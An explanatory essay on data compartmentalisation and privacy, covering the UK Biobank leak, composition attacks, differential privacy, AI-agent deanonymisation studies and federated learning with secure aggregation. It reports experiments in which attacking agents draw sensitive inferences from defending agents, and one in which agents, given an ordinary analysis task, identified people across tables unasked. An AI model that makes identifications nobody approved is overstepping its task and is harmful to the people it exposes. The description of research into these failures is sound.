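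On 23 April UK Biobank suspended the platform and notified 28,582 researchers. It has banned the hospitals it linked to two of the three listings. For the hospital whose project the third dataset came from, its report records only a letter. The charity first planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. A size limit would have been a crude filter, because a table with an identity number and one yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 500,000 people takes up about five megabytes, while legitimate results on millions of genetic variants can take up hundreds.

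The Oversight Committee went further and recommended checking all outputs. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, that preventing downloads of participants' data was the most important change, because the old weakness was "built on trust".

Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, promised a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first, then a limited number of manual checks, and automated checks by early 2027. Only institutions that were up to date with their training, annual reports and deletion of old data would regain access. The reopening was delayed. An outside security firm had approved the platform by 22 October, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the bodies that control health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*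 (2026), the notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening. Thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong lost access for more than six months because UK Biobank had put off the output check.

### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

An output check works on files, but some data cause harm as soon as someone reads them. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September article for the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The ratings are training data, and the contractors can't produce them without reading the conversations.

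The contractors don't see usernames. Some conversations come with a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which may include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first uses a model to remove personal information from the conversations, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

Cox saw several of the real prompts, along with instruction guides and the project's Slack channels. He didn't quote any of the prompts, to protect his sources. He mentions leaked documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts, but no break-in, so the most likely explanation is that an authorised reader showed him the material. That person may have had a good reason, since many users probably don't know that people read their conversations. But a blackmailer with the same job could have shown the same conversations to anyone.

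Better control of exports would hardly have helped, because a contractor can photograph a screen or remember what was on it. UK Biobank's tables, by contrast, are valuable because they cover half a million people, and nobody can memorise that much data. A secure research environment therefore protects large tables much better than it protects private conversations. For conversations, it matters more to remove identifying details before anyone reads them and to limit how many conversations each contractor sees.

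### Models trained on controlled genomic data

A trained model is hard to check before it leaves a secure research environment, because an inspector can't tell from its parameters whether they store a participant's records. UK Biobank's committee wants an urgent review of whether people could prompt models trained on its data to reproduce participants' records.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, already requires researchers to file a request for its controlled-access genomic data. The agreement they accept forbids them to share the data with anyone not named in the request. In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* extended these restrictions to generative models trained on the data. Researchers may share such a model, including its parameters, only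 with collaborators who also have approval. They may not keep the model after the project closes, but they can renew the project to continue using it. They also may not paste the data into a public AI tool.

NIH describes the rule as a temporary pause, introduced because models may memorise and leak the data. The rule closes a loophole, since sharing a model that has memorised records can amount to sharing the records themselves, but it also prevents researchers from releasing useful models that have memorised nothing. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, which would let other approved researchers test a model without anybody publishing it.

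In April 2025 the NIH also barred institutions in "countries of concern", which include China, from its controlled-access data. A similar ban at UK Biobank would have shut out the hospitals linked to the Xianyu listings, though not the American university with the careless researcher.

The NIH has since tightened the rules for the repositories themselves. NIH (2025) set common standards for security and for handling requests, and the last of these standards took effect in February 2026. NIH (2025) published a broader draft policy on participants' data in December 2025. That policy was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes, *Immediate* (2026). AMIA warned in its comments on the draft that overly prescriptive security standards would burden institutions with few resources.

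### Tiered access to pathogen data

UK Biobank and the NIH restrict access mainly to protect the people whose data they hold. Restricting access to data about dangerous viruses would instead protect the public, because a model trained on such data might help somebody design a worse virus.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, by how much the data would add to a model's dangerous abilities. Access rules get stricter as the level rises. The system is based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling live microbes. A related policy article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, recommends that governments and research funders impose such restrictions on a narrow set of data.

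There is some evidence that withholding data works. The teams behind Evo and ESM, two families of biology models, left out key training data such as the DNA of viruses that infect humans. This made the models much worse at dangerous tasks while preserving their useful abilities, according to the podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. But leaving data out of a model achieves little if anyone can download that data and train the model further on it. In one experiment, a model trained further in this way got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

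The main objection is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. A committee that met every two weeks would have seriously delayed that work.

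The proposers reply that the restrictions would be narrow, covering an estimated 1% of biological data, chiefly data that connect pathogen sequences to their effects. If so, a genome alone might stay public, and Moderna would have lost no time. This reply is less convincing for the pandemic's second year, when laboratories urgently needed to know which mutations weakened the protection from vaccines. Those same measurements would also teach a model to design a virus that escapes immunity. Approving laboratories in advance would shorten the wait, but it would also give attackers more valuable accounts to steal.

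Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, thinks it is unclear whether restricting only data on human pathogens would be enough. She recommends tiered access for the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. New data are the realistic target for restrictions, because nobody can recall pathogen data that thousands of people have already downloaded.

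### After a copy has left

UK Biobank is trying to get downloaded copies of its data deleted. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download the data before August 2024. Some 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their copies, even though their agreements have expired. About 1,200 projects could still lawfully hold copies in April 2026, and the last of them must delete theirs by April 2027.

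Preventing data from leaving the platform doesn't reduce the risk of leaks from copies that institutions already hold. Suppose that each institution with a copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,500 copies, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. With 700 copies, it is still about 50%.

UK Biobank's agreement lets it audit institutions, and the Oversight Committee wants it to do so where the risk is greatest. An auditor can find a forgotten file on a server but can't prove that no other copy exists, so UK Biobank largely has to trust the Second Xiangya Hospital's confirmation that it deleted its data.

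The charity now denies future access to institutions that have not deleted old data, which is its strongest remaining leverage. This gives a university that wants to start another study a reason to comply. A research group that finished its work in 2019 has much less reason to search its old drives, and someone who copied the data from a public code repository never needed UK Biobank's permission to get it.

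## Permitted pieces that together reveal what was withheld

A hospital committee approves a request for the average age of the ten patients in a drug trial, which is 52. A second committee approves a request for the average age of the nine patients who finished the trial, which is 50. The ten ages add up to 520 and the nine to 450, so the patient who dropped out is 70.

Neither committee released anyone's age. Both averages would also pass a common output-checking rule that forbids figures about groups smaller than some minimum, such as five. Premise 4, that what leaves a compartment does not reveal its contents, is true of each average alone but not of the two together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls a disclosure "composition" when it emerges only from combining several answers.

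### Hospital records and a voter list

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees. It removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought Cambridge's voter list, which gave the same three details next to each voter's name. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital records.

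Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the share at 63%, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 87% figure. The share is so high because there are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex for people under 80 (365 × 80 × 2), and most ZIP codes have far fewer residents than that.

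The agency had removed every detail that identified a patient on its own, and the city had published nothing about anyone's health. The Guardian's reporter applied the same method to UK Biobank's data, using a birth month and an operation.

### Finding one person in pooled DNA

A large enough set of averages over many people can also identify one of them. Geneticists used to publish tables showing how common each variant was among the patients in a study, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that an individual could be found in such a table, which geneticists had assumed was impossible.

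Their method needs the DNA profile of the person in question and the variant frequencies of a reference population with similar ancestry. At each position, it compares two distances:

D = |person − reference population| − |person − study group|

If D is positive, the person is closer to the study group than to the reference population. Suppose that 30% of the reference population's copies of a gene are variant A, and that the person has two copies of A, so her frequency is 100%. If she is one of 100 people in the study and the other 99 match the reference population, the study's frequency is 30.7%. Her frequency differs from the reference population's by 0.700 and from the study's by 0.693, so D is 0.007.

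The attacker can learn nothing from this alone, because the frequency in a group of 100 people varies by about 0.03 by chance. But over many positions the chance variations tend to cancel out, while her small contributions add up. Averaging over 500,000 positions would reduce the chance variation about 700-fold if the positions were independent. Neighbouring positions are correlated, so the real reduction is smaller, but Homer and colleagues could still detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

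Knowing that someone is in a study's patient group reveals that they have the disease. The NIH took tables of summary genetic data off the open web in 2008 because they could reveal who was in a study. It made most of them public again a decade later, after deciding that the risk was low for most studies.

### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

Both attacks depend on a particular kind of data. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a more general result about any database that answers too many questions too accurately.

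In their model, the database holds one yes-or-no secret about each of *n* people, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker can name any group of these people and ask how many have it. To protect the secrets, the owner makes the answers slightly wrong, by at most some number *E*.

An attacker who asks about every possible group can then search for any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within *E*. The people this list wrongly marks "yes" form a group whose true count is zero, so the owner's answer for that group was at most *E*. The list's own count for the group, which is the group's size, must be within *E* of that answer, so the group has at most 2*E* people. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2*E* people "no". With 1,000 patients and answers off by up to 10, the attacker therefore gets at least 960 patients right.

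Nobody could ask about every group that can be formed from 1,000 people, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are well below the square root of *n*, a computer can quickly recover nearly all the secrets from answers about somewhat more than *n* randomly chosen groups. For 10,000 patients the square root is 100, so answers that are off by a few patients would not protect them.

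The theorem requires that the attacker knows who is in each group, gets answers about a great many overlapping groups, and can rely on every answer being that accurate. A hospital that publishes one table a year does not meet these conditions, but a service that lets approved users submit programs and collect statistics might meet them within an afternoon, particularly if the user is an automated agent.

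### Differential privacy

An owner can escape the theorem by answering fewer questions or adding more noise. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, measures how much protection a given amount of noise provides. Let M be a method of producing results that involves some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

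Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. At an epsilon of 0, the record makes no difference. At 0.5, it can multiply the probability by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so a result that would appear 10% of the time without the record can appear at most 16.5% of the time with it. To publish a count at this level, a data owner typically adds random noise that changes the count by an average of two people, up or down, and might report a true count of 120 as 118 or 123.

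This guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including a voter list or a DNA profile. It does not stop anyone from learning general facts. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part.

### Twenty releases at 0.5

When an owner publishes several results about the same people, each with its own noise, the limits on the probability ratio multiply and the epsilons add. Twenty releases with an epsilon of 0.5 each can have a total epsilon of 10, which raises the limit from about 1.65 to e^10, or about 22,000. An attacker might initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain woman is in the database. One release can raise this to about 1 in 600 at most, but twenty could raise it to 96%.

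Real attacks may fall well short of this limit. Suppose the twenty releases all report the same count, and the attacker knows about everyone in it except one patient, so the true count must be 120 or 121. The attacker can guess correctly 61% of the time from one release, and about 79% of the time by averaging all twenty. But the owner can't rely on the attacker being this unsophisticated or on the twenty releases being this repetitive.

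More refined rules give a lower total when there are many releases with very small epsilons. A thousand releases at 0.01 also total 10 by simple addition, but a later theorem lowers this to about 1.8 if the owner accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem doesn't lower the total for twenty releases at 0.5.

### Who keeps the running total

Only someone who knows about every release concerning a person can work out that person's total. The hospital group described earlier keeps X-rays, genetic data and clinical notes in separate stores. Suppose each store has its own committee, which allows a total epsilon of 2 per year. Each committee believes it has limited the probability ratio to about 7. But the same patients are in all three stores, so their combined epsilon is 6, and the limit on the ratio is about 400.

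The group could avoid this problem by dividing its data by patient, for example with one store per city. Each patient's data would then be in a single store, so the other committees' releases would not affect that patient. Security teams often divide data by type instead, because some types are more sensitive than others, and this puts the same person's data in several stores.

The committees could share a record of what each has released and agree on how to divide one allowance. This record would have to include releases to different applicants, since they might exchange results or lose them to the same thief. It would also connect the compartments, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimize shared mechanisms. An intruder who could delete entries could make every committee believe there was allowance left. Many committees don't have a total to share, because they release exact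 figures, for which epsilon has no finite value.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests a version of this problem with AI agents. Several agents each held a separate table that was harmless alone, such as customers' names, purchases or insurance claims, and an attacking agent questioned them in turn. In one example, the attacker could infer from John's purchases of a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test that he was monitoring himself for a heart condition, though he hadn't been diagnosed with one.

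When each defending agent considered only its own table, the attacker failed in 31% of cases with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the defender, 34% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5. When the defenders shared their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer, the attacker failed in 86% to 90% of cases.

Some defences without shared records worked as well or better. In one, a single Qwen agent considered each question several times and refused if it objected even once. This stopped 97% of the attacks, but only 57% of harmless requests succeeded, compared with 70% when the agents shared records. A committee without shared records can therefore still protect people by turning down more legitimate work. The researchers made defence easier by telling the defenders which combinations were sensitive, which a real committee may not know. They also made the attack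 easier by giving the attacker a correct plan.

### An approved agent that links people unasked

An agent with permission to use two sources may also connect them without anyone intending it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tables of ten records each, with only one person appearing in both. They asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 out of 20 cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in at most five.

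The user in this experiment had a legitimate purpose and permission to use both tables, so premise 3 held, but the agent still made an identification that nobody had approved. An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's average identification rate on these tasks from 77% to 7% and slightly reduced the amount of work it completed.

### Buying the messages of failed companies

A growing trade in companies' internal records depends on the idea that removing names is enough. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* quotes an April 2026 Forbes report that cielo24, a captioning company that was closing down, had sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and other files as AI training data for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, arranged the sale. It has since handled more than 150 such deals through its data sales platform, according to Newsroom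 America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

The largest known sale was of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor for the data in August with a $10 million offer. A court filing released in November listed about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Microsoft Teams items, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. Brokers have also offered companies still in business $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

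SimpleClosure says it removes personal identifiers, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. But a message archive is useful for training agents because it shows who asked whom for what, and when. Suppose the head of payroll at a 30-person startup wrote that she would be away in March for an operation, and the seller replaced her name with "Person 14". Her LinkedIn page still says she ran payroll there that year. Anyone who matches Person 14 to that page can attribute all of Person 14's messages to her.

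Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well this sort of masking works. They created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly online, and had AI agents try to identify the people by searching the web. The best agents identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then ran standard software that masks names of people, places and organisations on 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The software had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the identifying details were in ordinary wording, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a period of time.

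Replacing the revealing details with false ones worked better, cutting the agents' average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it would make the archive less accurate as training data. Differential privacy is impractical for the messages themselves, because enough noise to hide one employee's contribution would make them unreadable. Developers can instead add the noise during training, including when they train language models or use federated training.

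No one in this trade tracks what a buyer's archives reveal in combination. SimpleClosure can judge what one startup's archive reveals, but the buyer may own a hundred others, including one from the company where one of that startup's employees worked next. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records, which could be matched against the messages.

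### When linkage is still hard

Defenders of masking can reply that most people in a masked dataset are safe in practice, because linking records takes effort and outside data. Ko and colleagues agree that this used to be true, because an attacker needed expertise, purpose-built software and many hours of checking.

The part about effort is now much weaker. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for an agent that tried to identify users of the forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts. It correctly identified 226 of 338 users and was wrong about 25. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available tools and a few plain-language instructions to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Anthropic had published the interviews without names.

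The part about outside data is better supported. The Hacker News users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that even with the links removed, such people are much easier to identify than most. Scientists publish papers that describe their projects, but when Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, most of them with people in other jobs, they could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). Ko and colleagues identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and the logs came from a group of at most 12 people.

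The reply is therefore strongest for someone who has little public information about them, whose text contains few unusual details, and who could be any of a very large number of people. It is weak against a former colleague, who already knows who ran payroll, and against a buyer who can compare the data with other archives. Even a low success rate can affect many people in a large dataset. Spirit's archive included 176,000 employee records, and 3.4% of them would be about 6,000 people.

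The reply also weakens over time because people keep publishing information about themselves and search tools improve. UK Biobank removed names from its data with the risks of the 2010s in mind, and institutions that still hold copies can compare them with what is public today.

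## Federated and distributed training: who can see what

UK Biobank is still asking hundreds of institutions to delete their copies of its data. Federated learning avoids this problem because data holders never hand over copies. Each holder trains the model on its own computers and sends out only a model update. Each holder is therefore a compartment, and its data stays private only if what leaves a compartment does not reveal its contents (premise 4).

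McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people type on their phones, including passwords and private messages, without collecting it.

### One round of federated averaging

Their algorithm, federated averaging, needs clients, which hold data and train locally, and a server, which combines the results. Suppose three estate agencies want a shared model that predicts the price of a flat as w × area, in thousands of dollars, but don't want to show each other their sales. Currently, w is 2. One round goes like this:

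1. The server chooses clients for the round and sends them the current model. It can use all three agencies, but if the clients were millions of phones it would pick a small random fraction.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often going through them several times. The first agency has 100 sales and ends up with w = 2.4. The second has 300 sales and gets 2.2, and the third has 600 and gets 1.9.
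3. Each client sends back its new parameter. Sending only the change, such as +0.4, amounts to the same thing, because the server knows where everyone started.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data.

In symbols, the last step is:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is client k's new parameter, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all clients in the round. For the agencies, this gives 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.04, and the next round starts from that value.

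The server never receives the sales records, but its operator can tell that the first agency's flats cost more per square metre than the third's. If an agency has only one sale, the operator could work out that flat's price per square metre.

Clients do a lot of training between messages because phones have slow connections. McMahan and colleagues needed only a tenth to a hundredth as many rounds as a method in which clients report after every step. But the clients must all start from the same parameters. When the researchers trained two models to read handwritten digits, each on a different 600 examples, averaging their parameters produced a better model than either one if both had started from the same parameters, and a very poor model if they hadn't.

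### Phones, institutions and shared customers

The clients may be a few institutions or millions of devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions hospitals that train together on medical records and banks that train together on payment data to detect fraud. A hospital is nearly always online and has a contract with the other participants. A phone takes part only when it is charging, on Wi-Fi and idle enough to finish the job. In one of Google's training runs for a Japanese keyboard, 35.5 million phones were available at some point in 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed.

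An attacker who breaks into a hospital gets the records of all its patients, compared with one person's data from a phone. It is also easier to hide one phone's update among thousands than one hospital's update among five.

In all these projects, the clients hold the same kind of data about different people. Two organisations may instead hold different facts about the same people. Suppose a bank knows its customers' incomes, a shop knows what they spend, and both want to predict who will miss a loan payment using a × income + b × spending. Federated averaging doesn't work here, because neither can train the whole model alone. The bank has to calculate a × income for each customer, the shop has to calculate b × spending, and somebody has to add the results.

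This arrangement reveals more. The bank and the shop must first match their records, and unless they use a special protocol, each learns who the other's customers are. They then exchange figures about individual customers throughout training, and anyone who knows *a* can calculate a customer's income from *a* × income. The hospital group that keeps X-rays, genetic data and clinical notes in separate stores would face the same problem if it trained one model on all three without merging them.

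### Spreading the work without dividing the data

Developers also spread training over many machines because one machine would take too long. In a data centre, each machine computes an update from a different batch of examples and the machines combine their updates, much as in federated averaging. But one developer owns all the data and typically keeps it where every machine can read it, so an intruder on any of the machines may be able to read all of it.

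Low-communication training lets distant sites train separately and combine their updates only occasionally. Five drug companies trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this way, according to *A new operational standard for industrial federation* by Apheris, which supplied the software. Each company had 16 graphics processors. An update took up about 2 gigabytes, too much to send over their connections after every batch, so the companies combined updates every ten training steps.

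That schedule reduces network traffic but doesn't protect the data. A company could use it across five of its own data centres, each holding a full copy of the dataset. If each site independently had a 5% chance of a breach each year, the chance of the whole dataset being exposed in a given year would be 23%, compared with 5% for a single site. In the OpenFold3 project, by contrast, each company's machines held only its own protein structures, so a breach at one site would have exposed roughly a fifth of the total.

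### What the attackers can do

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do, and a claim that a federated system is secure means little without one. Researchers commonly use four threat models.

An honest-but-curious server runs the algorithm correctly, but its operator inspects whatever it receives. In plain federated averaging, the server receives each client's update separately. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that for a simple model with a parameter for every word, the update reveals exactly which words someone typed. Later researchers have reconstructed text and images from the updates of more complex models. McMahan and colleagues also noted that the server doesn't need to keep an update after applying it. Deleting updates promptly reduces what an attacker could steal from the server.

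A malicious server departs from the algorithm. It may send out doctored models or invent clients that don't exist.

Colluding clients pool what they know to learn about another client. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, Zhou (2026) considers it common for banks and hospitals to follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, and assumes that some of them may collude with a server. Clients can also sabotage the model, which is an integrity problem.

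An outside intruder starts with no access. Zhou assumes that all connections are encrypted and that outsiders therefore learn nothing. Encryption protects against someone who listens in on the network, but not against someone who steals an administrator's password. An intruder who takes over an honest server can do everything a malicious server could, possibly without its owner noticing.

### Secure aggregation with three clients

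The server needs only the total of the updates to compute an average. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this total while hiding the individual updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Before sending anything, each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client will add to its update and the other will subtract from its own. A and B agree on 9, A and C on 2, and B and C on 4.

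| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 9 − 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 9 + 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | + 2 − 4 | −1 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel out, so the messages add up to the true total. The server can't work out the individual updates from the messages, because updates of 6, 3 and 3 with masks of 9, 4 and 8 would have produced the same three messages. Real protocols use whole numbers in a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, so an unusually large message isn't a sign of a large update. To get a weighted average, each client multiplies its parameters by its number of examples before masking them, and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples.

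The aim, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) define it in *Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Cyclic User Association*, is for the messages to reveal nothing more about the individual updates to anyone who already knows their sum. Meeting this condition perfectly requires truly random masks as long as the updates, which may contain millions of numbers. In practice, each pair of participants agrees on a short random seed and uses a formula to expand it into a long mask. The updates then stay secret only from attackers who lack the computing power to work out the seed.

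Suppose A and B collude. They know their own updates add up to 11, and they can calculate the total of 12 from the new model that the server sends everyone, so C's update must be 1. They don't need to break any cryptography, and a better protocol wouldn't stop them, since any method that reveals the correct total allows the same subtraction.

A malicious server can invent participants that collude with it. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that systems of this kind are open to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants. If the server picks one real phone and invents the rest of the group, it can subtract the invented updates from the total and read the real one.

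### Dropouts and the smallest safe group

Phones often drop out in the middle of a round. If C's battery dies before C sends its message, the server has only the messages from A and B, which add up to 13. Their actual updates add up to 11, and the extra 2 is left over from the masks they shared with C.

Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the standard solution in 2017. At the start, each client splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives them to the other clients. Rebuilding the secret takes a set number of pieces, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. When C disappears, the others hand over their pieces of C's secret, and the server uses them to remove the leftover 2.

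A server could abuse this by pretending that C had dropped out. It would collect the pieces, work out C's masks, and turn C's message of −1 back into 1. Each client therefore adds another mask that it shares with nobody. The other clients will help remove either C's private mask or the masks C shared with them, but never both.

*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this protocol can cope with a third of the clients dropping out. The paper's own design uses several intermediate servers to collect the masked updates and still works when only two clients remain. But each of those two can then subtract its own update from the sum and read the other's, so an organiser should set a minimum group size and discard any round that falls below it.

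The minimum number of remaining clients has to exceed the number that might collude. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that if at least U clients remain and up to T of them may collude, removing the leftover masks with perfect secrecy requires each client to send a further message at least 1/(U − T) times as long as an update. With 10 remaining clients and 6 possible colluders, that is a quarter of an update. With 9 possible colluders it is a full update, and with 10 no protocol can remove the masks with perfect secrecy.

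### Servers that cheat, and servers in pairs

Masks are less useful against a server that tampers with the model. Sultan and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which the server sends different models to different clients in the same round, chosen so that the sum reveals one client's update. The masks still cancel out, so nobody sees anything wrong. Sultan and colleagues counter this by checking that everyone received the same model, which works as long as at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest.

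Another option is to split each update between two servers. In Zhou's scheme, a client with an update of 4 might send 90 to one server and −86 to the other. Each server adds up the random-looking numbers it receives, and the two totals together give the true sum. An intruder on one server learns nothing about any client's update. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) describes a scheme in which clients add noise to their updates before splitting them among several servers, so even someone who broke into all the servers would find only noisy updates.

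These designs depend on the servers failing independently, as premise 2 requires. Zhou assumes that the two servers don't collude. Even if they don't, a thief who steals one password that opens both gets the same information that colluding servers could combine.

The table shows what an attacker can get, leaving aside what they could reconstruct from the updates.

| Attacker controls | Plain federated averaging | With secure aggregation (one server) |
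|---|---|---|
| One client | That client's data and the models it receives | The same |
| All clients but one | Their data and the last client's update | The same |
| The server, without cheating | Every client's updates | Only the sums |
| The server, cheating | Every client's updates, including responses to doctored models | In some cases, a single client's update |
| The server and one client | That client's data and every client's updates | That client's data and the sum of the others' updates |

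### Clipping and noise

The sum can itself reveal information about a client, for instance if that client's update is much bigger than everyone else's. To hide such a client with differential privacy, a system must first limit how much any client can change the sum, because otherwise no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

Clipping limits the size of the update each phone sends. If the limit is 1 and a phone's update is 3, the phone sends 1 instead. An update with many parameters has a length and a direction, like an arrow, and clipping shortens it without changing its direction. For example, an update of (3, 4) has a length of 5, so with a limit of 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping causes phones with unusual data to lose some of their influence on the model.

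The server then adds random noise to the sum. Suppose the noise typically changes the sum for a single parameter by 5, which is five times the most that any one client can contribute. With 6,500 phones, the average is then off by less than 0.001, which hardly affects the model. With five companies, it is off by 1, as much as the biggest update that clipping allows, and the model learns almost nothing from that round. Noise that hides a whole client therefore works much better for large groups of phones than for small groups of institutions.

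Clients that don't trust the server can add the noise themselves. If the server sees each update, every phone has to add enough noise to hide its own update, and the total noise from 6,500 phones is about 81 times (the square root of 6,500) what a trusted server would add. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so each phone can add a small share of the noise.

Clipping each phone's update protects everything its owner contributed to a round, however many messages they typed.

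Hiding one patient's contribution is a different task from hiding a whole hospital's, and it requires the hospital to clip each patient's effect and add noise during its own training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the individual user a natural unit to protect on phones, because each device already holds one person's data.

### Sealed hardware and remote attestation

Secure aggregation hides data from the server mathematically, while a trusted execution environment uses hardware. The environment is an isolated area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so in principle even the machine's operator can't read it.

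A phone's owner can't see whether a distant server has secure hardware or which program it runs, but remote attestation lets the phone check both. As *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes it, the operator first publishes the program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The server's hardware then signs a statement of the hash of the program it is running. The phone sends its data only if the signature is valid and the two hashes match.

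The phone still has to rely on the chip maker to have kept the signing keys safe, and on outside experts to have read the published program. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the company running the service don't work together against users.

### Google's keyboard

Google now trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in this way. Daly and colleagues describe the system:

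1. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment.
2. The phone checks a public log for the key service's software and for an access policy, which lists the only programs that may ever process the data.
3. It encrypts its training data, ties them to that policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a program on the list, running in suitable hardware.
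5. That program trains the model, adds noise and releases the result.

In this system, the raw training data leave the phone, but they are encrypted. That isn't federated learning by the definition used so far. In 2024, Google's researchers proposed a broader definition that requires clients to keep full control over their data and over which programs may use them, wherever the training takes place.

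Google says that its own staff who run the training can see only the results that the published program releases, and that outsiders can check whether the program is differentially private. In the older system, phones computed updates and used secure aggregation, but the phones' owners could not check what the server did.

Privacy also improved. Because all the data are available before training starts, the program can spread their use evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, it used each phone's data at most three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. Daly and colleagues report a total privacy loss, measured in zCDP, of 0.215 for the new English model and 0.641 for the model it was tested against. By a standard conversion, that lowers epsilon from about 6.6 to about 3.7, allowing a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. In a trial with 3.5 million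 phones in each group, people typed equally fast with both models. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The key service also solves the problem of an intruder deleting a shared privacy budget's record of what has already been released. Cheu and colleagues keep that record in the same store as the decryption keys, so anyone who wipes it destroys the keys as well.

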